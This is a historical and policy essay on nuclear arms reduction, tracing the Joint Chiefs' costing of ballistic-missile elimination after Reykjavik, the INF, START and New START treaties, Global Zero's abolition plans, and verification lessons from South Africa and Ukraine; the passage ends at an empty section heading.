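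The Chiefs described the difficulties to Reagan on 19 December, according to the minutes, *JCS Meeting with the President*, also in Foreign Relations of the United States. Crowe said that halving strategic forces in five years would not endanger deterrence, but that eliminating ballistic missiles in ten would mean adjusting "our thinking in every area". General Larry Welch of the Air Force expected to need tens of billions of dollars for more bombers and cruise missiles to get through Soviet air defences, and tens of billions more to defend against Soviet bombers and cruise missiles. General John Wickham of the Army wanted $180 billion to finish modernising the ground forces within the ten years. Reagan assured them he was not "living in a dream world".

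The final report was more than a hundred pages long, and Linhard and a colleague, Linton Brooks, suspected that the Chiefs had read only the eight-page summary. Frank Carlucci, by then national security adviser, sent Reagan that summary in April 1987 with a covering memorandum, *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles*. The Chiefs had concluded that the United States could reach zero ballistic missiles by 1996 either without more risk or without more cost, but not both. Keeping risk constant would cost $388.1 billion more than the directive allowed.

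| What the Chiefs wanted to buy | Extra cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Strategic offensive forces | 136.7 |
| Shorter-range nuclear forces | 2.7 |
| Air defences | 36.2 |
| Ships, submarines and aircraft to hunt Soviet submarines | 37.0 |
| Defences against hidden ballistic missiles | 37.2 |
| Conventional forces | 138.3 |
| Total | 388.1 |

The Chiefs recommended putting off the goal of zero missiles and pursuing the 50% cut in strategic weapons first.

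Shultz had already heard the figures at a briefing on 25 February. According to *JCS Briefing on Response to NSDD 250*, the record in Foreign Relations of the United States, he worked out that the plan would cost about $30 billion a year after inflation, roughly a tenth of the $312 billion defence budget proposed for 1988. He thought the administration could tell the public that this was the price of "getting out from under this terrible threat". When he saw the projected numbers of American weapons and Soviet targets, he called it "a hell of a deal".

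Shultz also objected to the Chiefs' claim that expecting the money was unrealistic. He called this a political judgement and said their job was to tell the president what a given level of safety would cost. Weinberger replied that Congress never supported large increases for more than two or three years in a row, whereas three or four people could set the Soviet budget. Crowe defended the recommendation on military grounds, arguing that a 50% cut would let the United States try out deep reductions before going further.

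### How much depended on the damage requirement

The Chiefs' requirement explains much of the cost of new offensive weapons. Ballistic missiles made up nearly two-thirds of American strategic nuclear forces. But Crowe told Congress around January 1988, in a report attached to the *Letter From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Crowe)*, that Soviet missiles made up less than 15% of the targets those forces had to cover. Eliminating missiles on both sides would therefore have removed most American weapons but left most of their targets.

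As a simplified example, suppose 100 American weapons were assigned to 100 Soviet targets. Eliminating missiles would leave about 35 weapons and 85 targets, so the United States would have to build about 50 new weapons to cover every target. If its leaders decided that the ability to destroy half of the remaining targets was enough to deter an attack, they would need only seven or eight new weapons.

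Crowe partly acknowledged this at the February briefing. When Shultz said he was reassured that the United States would always have enough weapons, Crowe answered that the result was "built into the analysis". The Chiefs had started from the damage they wanted to be able to do and then calculated the cost.

The requirement doesn't explain the conventional forces, which accounted for more than a third of the bill. William Cockell, another member of the National Security Council staff, thought this was the weakest part of the Chiefs' argument. If the new bombers and cruise missiles could deter the Soviets as well as the old missiles had, he didn't see why the United States would also need a much bigger army. In *JCS Meeting with the President* (1987), he called the conventional requirement "essentially an assertion at this point, with little analysis to back it up". He wrote that in January,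 before the final report, but the summary still presented these forces as a hedge against Soviet actions that the Chiefs found hard to predict.

Removing both the strategic offensive forces and the conventional forces would leave $113.1 billion, or about $9 billion a year if Shultz's conversion is right. That is less than a third of the original price but still more than the directive allowed. The Chiefs' general conclusion therefore holds even without their most questionable assumptions, though partly because Reagan had ruled out any extra money in advance.

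Most of the remaining bill depended on what the Soviets would build. The Chiefs expected them to have about 450 bombers and up to 2,000 sea-launched cruise missiles by 1996. A treaty limiting those weapons could have made the American defences cheaper, and Keel had asked the Chiefs to look into limits on the cruise missiles. But the $388 billion figure may also have been too low. Weinberger noted that the study could not fully assess the risk of a Soviet breakout, in which Moscow would suddenly rebuild its missiles.

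Weinberger also pointed out a more basic omission, which was that the Chiefs had not compared how much damage the United States might suffer with and without ballistic missiles. He thought that with the missiles gone and the new air defences in place, the country could significantly limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack for the first time since the early 1960s. The Chiefs mentioned this benefit but did not weigh it against the cost. Even so, Weinberger considered the cost "really quite unachievable".

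The study also contains little about what abolition would have cost, because Reagan had not asked about it. A treaty eliminating all nuclear weapons would have removed the need for $139.4 billion of new ones and much of the need for defences against Soviet bombers and cruise missiles. It might have increased the cost of conventional forces, since NATO could no longer have threatened to use nuclear weapons.

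Brooks and Linhard didn't accept all the Chiefs' reasoning, but they saw no point in arguing. In *JCS Response to NSDD–250*, they advised Carlucci to "quietly close the door" on further military analysis. They did not want a written reply to the Chiefs, because a leak could produce headlines about Reagan backing down. Reagan approved Carlucci's recommendation to take no further action until the Soviets showed some interest.

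Carlucci was right that the Soviets had shown no interest in eliminating only ballistic missiles. But American officials had narrowed the proposal to a version Gorbachev had already turned down at Reykjavik, and then cited his refusal as a reason to stop studying it.

### Thatcher, the allies and the nuclear guarantee

Thatcher met Reagan at Camp David on 15 November 1986. They agreed to give priority to a treaty on medium-range missiles, a 50% cut in strategic weapons and a ban on chemical weapons. They also reaffirmed that NATO's strategy required nuclear deterrence. Their statement did not mention eliminating ballistic missiles. Reagan confirmed his support for Britain's purchase of Trident, an American ballistic missile launched from submarines. The United States probably could not have kept supplying Trident if it had given up its own ballistic missiles.

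In December, Reagan told the Chiefs he had also said to Thatcher that serious negotiations on chemical and conventional forces would have to take place before the missiles were eliminated, so that the West did not end up in an inferior position. Eliminating the missiles would therefore depend on further difficult talks. The Camp David agreement also helped end the Chiefs' study. Brooks and Linhard cited Reagan's promise to Thatcher to put the 50% cut first as one reason it was pointless to debate the Chiefs' conclusions.

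Other governments had similar objections. In *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*, James Graham Wilson, the State Department historian who compiled the documents on the study, describes a January 1987 CIA assessment (Wilson, 2025). The agency expected the NATO allies, especially Britain and France, to keep opposing the elimination of American and Soviet missiles. It also expected concern in China, which had long called for abolition but relied entirely on ballistic missiles to deter the Soviet Union.

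The European allies worried about extended deterrence, which included the threat to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet conventional attack. General Paul Kelley of the Marine Corps told Reagan that the nuclear umbrella had "really depended on ballistic missiles". According to the Chiefs' summary, if a nuclear response took hours instead of minutes, the Soviets might expect to have time to prevent or weaken it, and so be less afraid to start a conventional war.

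Reagan had argued the opposite in NSDD-250, that an American president would be readier to defend Europe if Soviet missiles could no longer destroy American cities within half an hour. Both arguments are plausible, and the Chiefs concluded that the effect would depend on how the Soviets judged American and allied willingness to escalate. The allies had little reason to find out which was right. They could have compensated with larger armies, but Wickham complained at the February briefing that they had never been willing to pay for the conventional forces their own strategy required.

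In *The Reykjavik Revolution* (1986), published in the Washington Post, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger made the broader objection that the summit proposals put deterrence itself in question. He criticized even the 50% cut, because he thought it would not effectively address the vulnerability of the remaining forces. The plan that Reagan's government studied would still have left thousands of American nuclear weapons to protect the allies, while abolition would have left none.

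### Gorbachev's concession on testing

Gorbachev had moved towards Reagan's position before Reagan signed NSDD-250. On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing tests of missile defences "in the air, on the test sites on the ground, but not in space". Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for almost three decades, considered this a serious concession. The members debated when to reveal it, because Gorbachev believed the Americans were "perverting and revising Reykjavik". He hoped to make progress when Shevardnadze met Shultz in Vienna in early November.

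Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev had now largely accepted Reagan's terms for SDI. This overstates the change a little, because the Reagan administration also claimed a right to test in space. But Reagan had mainly argued at the summit that engineers must eventually work outside the laboratory, and Gorbachev's new position would have allowed that. If Gorbachev had offered it on 12 October, Reagan would have found it much harder to refuse.

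In Vienna, Shultz would not discuss the new Soviet proposals on what the ABM Treaty allowed. Savranskaya and Blanton think the proposals came too late because of the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua. The scandal damaged Reagan's popularity and forced out his national security adviser, John Poindexter. Carlucci, who replaced him, had no interest in abolition.

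The directive signed a few days before the Vienna meeting probably mattered more to the refusal there than Iran-Contra did. It had committed the administration to a missile-only proposal and to its own view of the testing rules, while the scandal had barely begun and Poindexter did not resign until 25 November. Iran-Contra may explain why nobody reopened the question that winter. Wilson says he doesn't know whether it kept Reagan from overriding the Chiefs and the CIA.

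A deal on testing would not have been enough, because the two governments would still have disagreed about whether to eliminate bombers, and Reagan was about to promise Thatcher that the deeper cuts could wait.

### The INF Treaty, START and what they replaced

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an agreement on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI. Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, thinks Soviet scientists had persuaded Gorbachev that deep cuts in nuclear weapons would alone destroy the case for space-based defences. In *Reagan, Gorbachev and Reykjavik (II)* (2014), Krepon calls SDI a victim of the summit's successes. Congress was already limiting SDI's budget, and the next president, George H. W. Bush, concentrated on land- and sea-based interceptors.

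Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those carrying the 100 warheads that each side would have kept under the Reykjavik terms. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's *К 40летию встречи Михаила Горбачева и Рональда Рейгана в Рейкьявике* (2026).

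The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed in July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, the ceilings that Akhromeyev and Nitze had agreed on overnight at Reykjavik. It also kept their lenient rule for counting the weapons on bombers, so actual warhead totals could exceed 6,000. Podvig also counts the end of nuclear testing among the Reykjavik topics that later produced results, although the 1996 treaty banning all tests has never entered into force.

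The two treaties account for only part of the fall in the world's arsenals since 1986. In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev also withdrew thousands of battlefield weapons without a treaty, and the Soviet Union's collapse removed much of the reason for keeping such large forces.

Krepon credits the summit with opening the way to these cuts, and argues that Reagan did more damage to nuclear orthodoxy than all his predecessors combined. The American documents partly support this. Before the summit, officials had hoped at best for a limit on missile warheads. Two months after it, the Chiefs and Weinberger were treating a 50% cut as the safe option. But the ideas behind both treaties predated Reykjavik. Reagan had proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in 1981, and he and Gorbachev had endorsed the principle of a 50% strategic cut at their Geneva meeting in 1985. At Reykjavik, the two governments turned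 those ideas into agreed numbers, and each learned how far the other would go.

The other reading is that the cuts took the place of abolition. The Chiefs explicitly offered the 50% cut as an alternative to zero missiles, and Reagan's staff used it as a reason to stop the analysis. When Reagan urged his advisers to "go for the gold" in February 1988, he meant finishing START. The timing counts against the stronger claim that the treaties prevented abolition, because work on zero missiles had stopped by April 1987, eight months before the INF Treaty and four years before START. By then the cost, the allies' opposition and the disagreement with Moscow had blocked the proposal. The smaller agreements took its place and gave neither government a reason to try again.

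They also proved easier to undo than their negotiators hoped. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile that violated it, which Russia denied. In *Reykjavik Summit, 40 years on* (2026), IPPNW, an international federation of doctors that campaigns for abolition, describes arms control as "in tatters". Most of the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty have not been replaced, but since 2019 no treaty has prevented either country from building such missiles again.

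## The Global Zero campaign and its plan for abolition by 2030

Twenty years after Reykjavik, several prominent Americans took up abolition, including two who had resisted it in the 1980s. On 4 January 2007 the Wall Street Journal published *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, by George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn. Shultz had said "Let's do it" at the summit, while Kissinger had criticised its proposals. Perry had been Bill Clinton's defence secretary, and Nunn had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. The article followed a conference on Reykjavik at Stanford University, and several participants endorsed the article, including William Crowe. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Crowe had advised Reagan to put off eliminating even ballistic missiles.

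### Why former officials changed their minds

The four men thought nuclear weapons had been essential during the Cold War, but argued that deterrence was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective" because other countries, and perhaps terrorists, were getting the bomb. North Korea had just tested one and Iran was enriching uranium. New nuclear states would lack the safeguards against accidents and unauthorised launches that Washington and Moscow had built over decades. There would also be more possible conflicts to deter, since two nuclear-armed states make one pair and nine make 36, although most of those pairs are not enemies. The threat of retaliation might not deter a terrorist group with no territory to hit.

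These dangers don't necessarily call for abolition. The number of American submarines would make no difference to a terrorist with a stolen bomb. Securing weapons and bomb material, as the article recommended, would do more good. Someone who wanted to keep nuclear weapons forever could support that and most of the article's other proposals, which were longer warning times, further cuts in arsenals, ratification of the nuclear test ban, an end to producing bomb material and international control of uranium enrichment.

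Shultz and colleagues gave a political reason for tying the list to abolition. Other countries would have to accept tighter inspections and limits on their nuclear industries, and they increasingly doubted that the nuclear powers meant to keep their side of the NPT bargain. Without the goal of zero, they would not see the measures as "fair or urgent". This argument is plausible, but it may overrate how much a promise to disarm would persuade other countries. If Robichaud is right that security guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions did most to stop the bomb spreading, a sincere commitment to zero would have won less cooperation than Shultz and colleagues hoped.

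The article set no date for zero and did not ask the United States to disarm alone. Shultz and colleagues later wrote four more articles for the same newspaper, including one in January 2010 titled "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent".

### The launch in Paris

Global Zero began in December 2008 with a two-day conference in Paris. More than 100 politicians, diplomats, retired officers and scholars attended from countries including the United States, Russia, India and Pakistan. Richard Burt, formerly the chief American negotiator on the START treaty, chaired the conference. In *Nuclear weapons can be eliminated* (Tashiro, 2009), a report for the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, Burt argues for abolition for the same reason as the 2007 article, that the weapons would keep spreading until a country or a terrorist group used one. He expected elimination to take 20 to 30 years.

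The campaign relied on former officials to persuade current ones. Signatories of its declaration included Jimmy Carter, Mikhail Gorbachev, Kennedy's defence secretary Robert McNamara, a former chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs and a former Indian national security adviser. After the conference, delegations went to Washington and Moscow to argue for the programme, according to The Nation's *Zero Nukes*. Jessica Sleight, who joined the staff in 2013, recalls in *Remarks for the inaugural Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2023) that the founders, Bruce Blair and Matt Brown, wanted "an effective inside game and a bold public movement". By Global Zero's count, the public movement grew to more than 175 campus chapters in 29 countries. The campaign also helped produce a documentary film.

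The former insiders could get meetings with presidents, but they couldn't commit their governments to anything. Nobody from Iran, Israel or North Korea attended the conference. The Indian and Pakistani participants defended their countries' decisions to build the bomb, though they agreed that abolition would be best if a nation's security could be assured. Carter warned that deep American cuts might lead Japan to build weapons of its own. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat who headed the Pugwash disarmament conferences, told Tashiro he was a little disappointed by the lack of urgency.

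### The Action Plan, phase by phase

The Paris conference had sketched five phases ending in 2035. In June 2009 a commission of Global Zero's members published a firmer four-phase plan that brought the date forward to 2030, mainly by allowing seven years instead of ten for the last reductions. The commission included Burt, the former Republican senator Chuck Hagel and Igor Yurgens, an adviser to the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev. Kyodo News' *Group favors 4-step plan to scrap nuclear weapons by 2030* (2009) quotes their warning that the world was nearing a "proliferation tipping point".

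The table sets the phases in Global Zero's *Action Plan* beside what happened.

| Phase | What the plan called for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 2010–2013 | The United States and Russia negotiate cuts to 1,000 warheads each, to carry out by 2018. Other nuclear-armed states prepare for talks. | New START capped deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each. The two countries never agreed a limit on total warheads. |
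| 2: 2014–2018 | All nuclear-armed states ratify an accord. The United States and Russia go down to 500 each by 2021. The others freeze their arsenals until 2018, then cut in proportion. | The nuclear-armed states negotiated no accord. |
| 3: 2019–2023 | States negotiate and ratify a "global zero accord" with a schedule for elimination. | The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and Russia suspended New START in 2023. |
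| 4: 2024–2030 | Every arsenal halves by 2025 and reaches zero by 2030. | New START expired in February 2026, and the number of usable warheads is rising. |

Under the plan's schedule, the United States and Russia would each have had no more than 250 warheads by the end of 2025, but each had more than 5,000, including retired ones. China, which was supposed to freeze its arsenal and then shrink it, now has about 620.

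The phase 1 limit of 1,000 covered all warheads, including those in storage and the short-range weapons that no treaty had limited. The plan placed these cuts after the treaty that Washington and Moscow were already negotiating to replace START. That treaty, New START, therefore preceded phase 1, which never produced an agreement.

The schedule was physically feasible. In 2009 the United States was dismantling about 350 warheads a year and Russia about 450. At that pace they would have needed 25 years to dismantle 20,000, roughly the number the plan had to eliminate. The commission wanted them to return to their historical averages of 1,000 and 1,500 a year, which would have cut the time to eight years. It pointed out that they had already destroyed more than 40,000 in the previous twenty years. But the two governments no longer thought they needed those weapons, while the last warheads to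 go under the plan would have been the ones they valued most. Many strategists also thought a world at or near zero would be unstable.

The legal conditions were harder to meet. The second-phase accord would enter into force only when every state with nuclear weapons had ratified it. The final accord also required ratification by every country capable of building them. Any one of these states could therefore stop the process by not ratifying. The rule protected countries from disarming while a rival stayed armed, so dropping it would have made it even harder to persuade them to accept the plan.

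The commission acknowledged that governments would first ask whether zero served their interests, and it was still examining the regional and political disputes that would shape their answers. Its published plan was mostly a timetable. At the campaign's 2010 summit, Dhanapala noticed another gap. The plan divided countries into those with nuclear weapons and those able to build them, but most states were in neither group, as he pointed out in *Building an International Commitment to Global Zero* (2010). Many of those states later negotiated a ban without the nuclear powers.

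### Obama's promise in Prague

The campaign's best chance of influence was Barack Obama. Perry and other advisers had helped persuade him to adopt the goal of abolition when he was a candidate, according to Physics Today's *Obama aiming for a nuclear weapons free world*. On 1 April 2009 he and Medvedev committed their countries to that goal. Four days later, in *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic* (2009), he declared "America's commitment to seek the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons".

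Obama immediately added that the goal would not be reached quickly, "perhaps not in my lifetime". He was 47, so the remark suggested a date well after Global Zero's target of 2030. He also said that as long as nuclear weapons existed, the United States would keep an arsenal able to deter any adversary and would guarantee that protection to its allies. Kevin Martin, who ran the campaign group Peace Action, told the Los Angeles Times for *A planet free of nuclear weapons* that it was "very disappointing".

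The condition about keeping an arsenal was compatible with the Action Plan, in which all the nuclear-armed states would reach zero together. But submarines and missiles wear out and take decades to develop, so a government that intends to stay armed until the end has to keep ordering replacements. Allied governments may have found the condition reassuring. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all welcomed the speech, as the Arms Control Association reported, even though British and French officials had fought Reagan's much narrower proposal in 1986.

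Obama listed several nearer steps:

- A new treaty with Russia by the end of the year. He and Medvedev signed it in April 2010.
- American ratification of the test ban treaty. The Senate had rejected it in 1999, and Obama never got it to a second vote.
- A treaty to stop making fissile material for weapons. Governments have still not begun formal negotiations on one.
- An effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. It led to four international summits and real but incomplete progress.

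Obama endorsed Global Zero's goal of abolition but not its 2030 timetable. The campaign still quotes his promise that it would "always have a partner in me and my administration".

### New START and the price of ratification

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* summarises the limits for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead regardless of its load, much like the rule Akhromeyev and Nitze settled on at Reykjavik. It did not limit warheads in storage or short-range weapons, so Russia can have about 4,400 usable warheads today without having openly broken the cap.

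Ratification needed two-thirds of the Senate, so Obama needed Republican votes. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who led the Republicans on the issue, wanted money for the nuclear arsenal in return. Congress had already required the administration to submit a modernisation plan with the treaty. In the May 2010 version, the administration promised $80 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads, and "well over $100 billion" for missiles, submarines and bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In November it raised the first figure to more than $85 billion, with $4.1 billion of new money in the first five years, according to the White House's *An Enduring Commitment to the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2010).

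A week later Kyl and Corker (2010), in *Progress in Defining Nuclear Modernization Requirements*, told their Republican colleagues that they could not support reductions without adequate attention to modernisation. Bob Corker was a senator from Tennessee, where the government planned a new uranium plant. The Arms Control Association, in *Sen. Kyl Attempts to Kill New START with More Quibbles*, accused Kyl of "trying to move the goalposts". The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with Corker voting for it and Kyl against.

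The dates in the modernisation plan conflicted with Global Zero's. The White House's *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010) scheduled the first of a new class of missile submarines to begin patrols in 2029, a year before all nuclear weapons were supposed to be gone. The Navy would start building it in 2019, when governments were meant to open talks on the final accord.

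The existing submarines were due to start retiring in 2027 whatever the Senate did, and the administration had committed itself to modernisation before Kyl obtained the extra $4.1 billion, so Obama did not simply trade a trillion-dollar arsenal for a modest treaty. But the bargain did make the programme much harder to cut later. By 2013 spending had fallen below the projections, and *New START and Nuclear Modernization Funding* (Reif, 2013) describes how Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee cited the shortfall when they tried to block money to implement the treaty.

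The costs have since grown far beyond the 2010 figures. The latest official estimate, the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), is $946 billion over ten years.

| Part of the estimate, 2025–2034 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating and sustaining nuclear forces | 357 |
| Modernising missiles, submarines, bombers and their weapons | 309 |
| Modernising laboratories and production facilities | 72 |
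| Modernising command, communications and early warning | 79 |
| Allowance for costs above budget | 129 |
| Total | 946 |

Modernisation itself is therefore about $460 billion, plus part of the allowance. The total is 25% above the Congressional Budget Office's 2023 estimate and more than double the $400 billion it projected in 2017. The estimates cover different decades and include inflation, so the comparison exaggerates the growth. But Landay reports for Reuters that the latest figure leaves out an 81% cost overrun on Sentinel, the new land-based missile.

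### How the last treaty ended

New START worked largely as intended for its first decade, and in February 2021 the two governments used the treaty's one option for a five-year extension. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Putin argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and NATO were supporting Ukraine, which Russia had invaded the year before. He still promised to respect the treaty's caps, and the Biden administration did the same (Breaking Defense, 2026). After the suspension, each country had to rely on its own satellites and intelligence to check the other.

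In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but that his government never formally replied. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty lapsed, Trump wrote that it had been "badly negotiated" and that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" one. His officials wanted the new treaty to include China and to cover Russia's short-range weapons.

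China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, answered that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", because the United States and Russia had to make cuts first. Podvig told The Moscow Times (2026) that Washington could have kept the limits for another year while seeking a deal with Beijing. He seems right, since an informal promise would have needed no Senate vote, and Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. The administration may have wanted the freedom to respond to China's build-up by putting stored warheads back on missiles. Its undersecretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, mentioned that capacity in Geneva the day after the treaty expired.

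Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Moscow would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. But for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps long-range nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

On 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons together for the first time. They met for 80 minutes and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that the five NPT nuclear powers have had such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. Their 2022 joint statement had at least mentioned the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey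 Ryabkov, told reporters it could be a starting point but that there were no grounds to expect talks soon (Sputnik, Russian news agency, 2026).

### The campaign's own account, and a new date

Global Zero kept revising its proposals. In 2012 a commission led by James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed that the United States and Russia cut to 900 weapons each (The Simons Foundation, *Global Zero U.S. Nuclear Policy Commission Report*, 2012). Hagel, who had helped to launch the Action Plan, became Obama's defence secretary the following year. His appointment was about as good as an insider campaign could hope for, but the government adopted neither plan.

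About a decade later the campaign concluded that its original, expert-led approach was no longer working. Global Zero's *Consolidation and Redesign* credits that approach with earlier victories but concedes that "progress has stalled" and that the movement had lost ground. The campaign now saw disarmament as "less a contest of ideas and more a social and political struggle". In 2022 it merged with Beyond the Bomb, a group that organised grassroots supporters, partly because the MacArthur Foundation was withdrawing from nuclear policy. By the campaign's estimate, the foundation supplied more than half the field's funding.

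Global Zero's revised plan moves the target date for abolition to 2045. The United States and Russia would first cut to 1,100 warheads each, and then they and China would go down to 300. A treaty among all nine nuclear-armed states would take the remaining weapons out of service within two years and require their destruction by 2045. The campaign welcomed other countries' progress on a legal ban, but insisted that abolition was impossible without including the nuclear-armed states in negotiations.

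In an undated appeal for donations, Global Zero has since announced that it is suspending operations after a year of "financial uncertainty and stress". It is keeping its website and analysis online.

### What stopped the plan

The Global Zero plan missed its first deadline at the end of 2013, before Russia annexed Crimea. Russia's conduct is therefore only part of the explanation for the plan's failure, although its invasion of Ukraine and suspension of New START would certainly have wrecked the later phases. States were supposed to finish ratifying the final accord in 2023. By November of that year, the plan was ten years behind, and the UN's disarmament chief said that the long decline in arsenals appeared to have ended, according to UNODA.

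In Berlin in June 2013, Obama proposed cutting deployed long-range warheads by up to a third below the New START limit, to a little over 1,000. Russia did not take up the offer. Its officials objected to American missile defences, much as Gorbachev had at Reykjavik, and wanted other nuclear-armed states to join any further cuts. The proposal would still have fallen well short of phase 1 of the Global Zero plan, because it covered only deployed weapons.

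American politics would probably have been the next obstacle. New START was a modest treaty, yet Obama had needed months of bargaining and a large spending plan to get it through a Senate in which Democrats held a clear majority. A treaty limiting all warheads to 1,000 would probably have been much harder to pass, though Russia's refusal meant that Obama never had one to submit. The United States was more clearly responsible in 2026, when Putin offered to keep New START's limits, although without restoring inspections, and Trump let them expire.

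One refusal was enough to stop the whole plan, because phases 2 to 4 could not begin until Washington and Moscow had agreed on the first cut. It is hard to see what other order would have worked, since the two countries had 96% of the world's warheads and China would not reduce its arsenal before they did. The order also hid how little the other governments had agreed to. If phase 1 had succeeded, Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, would have had to open them to a full audit within five years, and North Korea would have had to admit inspectors without notice.

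Russia's refusal to negotiate a second treaty did most to stop the plan while it was still on schedule. American politics would have limited what Russia could obtain even if it had been willing to negotiate, but contributed more to the end of New START than to the failure of phase 1. The first step has since become harder because China still wants the two largest nuclear powers to cut first, while the United States now wants China included from the start. The 2045 plan also begins with a cut by the United States and Russia alone.

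## Whether a world without nuclear weapons could be verified and stable

Under Global Zero's plan, inspectors would have to confirm that every nuclear-armed state had given up its last warhead, and governments would have to trust that nobody would quickly build more. The closest precedent is South Africa, the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

### South Africa's seven devices

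Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was on the team that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent to South Africa in 1993. Kelley (2020) writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that the country had built five usable weapons and a sixth device that it could only have exploded underground as a demonstration. It never finished a seventh. The devices used highly enriched uranium, which contains a large share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each held 50 to 60 kg of it.

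President F. W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear devices destroyed on 26 February 1990. The country joined the NPT in 1991, but he did not tell parliament about the weapons until 24 March 1993. He said then that the threat had passed, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was over. Many observers suspect that his government also didn't want an African National Congress government to inherit the bomb.

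Kelley's history suggests that South Africa's nuclear weapons were easy to give up. They were unsuited to the war the country was fighting on its borders, the armed forces showed little interest in them, and the government had decided in 1985 to stop after seven. The case is therefore better evidence about inspection than about what would persuade a country that relies on its nuclear weapons to give them up.

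IAEA inspectors were already checking South Africa's uranium when de Klerk made his announcement. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who worked for the agency, recall that it then had to add nuclear weapons specialists to the team. About a dozen people compared the production records with measurements of the remaining uranium, while others examined the workshops and equipment. IAEA employees are not supposed to learn how to design a bomb, so only Kelley, who had an American security clearance, could study the designs.

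The inspectors could not watch the devices being destroyed, because South Africa had already dismantled them in secret. They could only check whether the uranium, the buildings and the surviving documents fitted the government's account. Kelley says the inspectors confirmed that the government's declarations were correct. Showing that the declarations were complete was harder, partly because the government had destroyed many of the programme's records. South African History Online reports that officials gave the agency thousands of other pages to help it reconstruct what the country had produced.

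The IAEA's main visits to South Africa took five months, from April to August 1993, and it confirmed the dismantlement in August 1994, four and a half years after de Klerk's order. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) notes that after inspectors reported on the weapons in September 1993, they were still checking whether the country had declared all its low-enriched uranium.

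This was about as favourable a case as inspectors could hope for. The government expected to lose power and wanted a clear record of what it had done. The programme was also very small. Seven devices would have needed roughly 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, so a 1% error in accounting for it would have been 4 kg, far too little for another device of the same design.

The IAEA kept little of what it learned. Kelley writes that almost none of the detailed records could be found in 2004. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the next year.

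### Ukraine and the value of a promise

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, along with many shorter-range ones. It sent them all to Russia, the last in June 1996, and received reactor fuel and financial help in return. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it, but they did not promise to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

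Many people now cite Ukraine as proof that a country should never give up nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep them to deter Russia. Bill Clinton, whose administration helped negotiate the deal for Ukraine to give them up, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, but added that Ukraine was choosing NATO.

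The usual reply is that Ukraine never had a working deterrent to give up. The warheads were on its soil, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine's skilled missile engineers might eventually have gained control of the weapons, but the country would have had to maintain them without Russian help while Washington and Moscow both pressed it to disarm. It is hard to say whether Ukraine could have held out long enough to build a usable arsenal, or whether Russia would have attacked earlier to prevent this.

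A country considering disarmament can learn from Ukraine, where Russia broke a written promise and the other signatories sent weapons and money but did not fight. Ukraine's case is a weaker argument against abolition, because Ukraine disarmed next to a neighbour that kept thousands of warheads. Under a treaty like Global Zero's, Russia would have had to disarm too. But Ukraine would still have faced a much larger conventional army, and other governments would have had to be willing to enforce the treaty against Russia.

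### Confirming that a warhead is real

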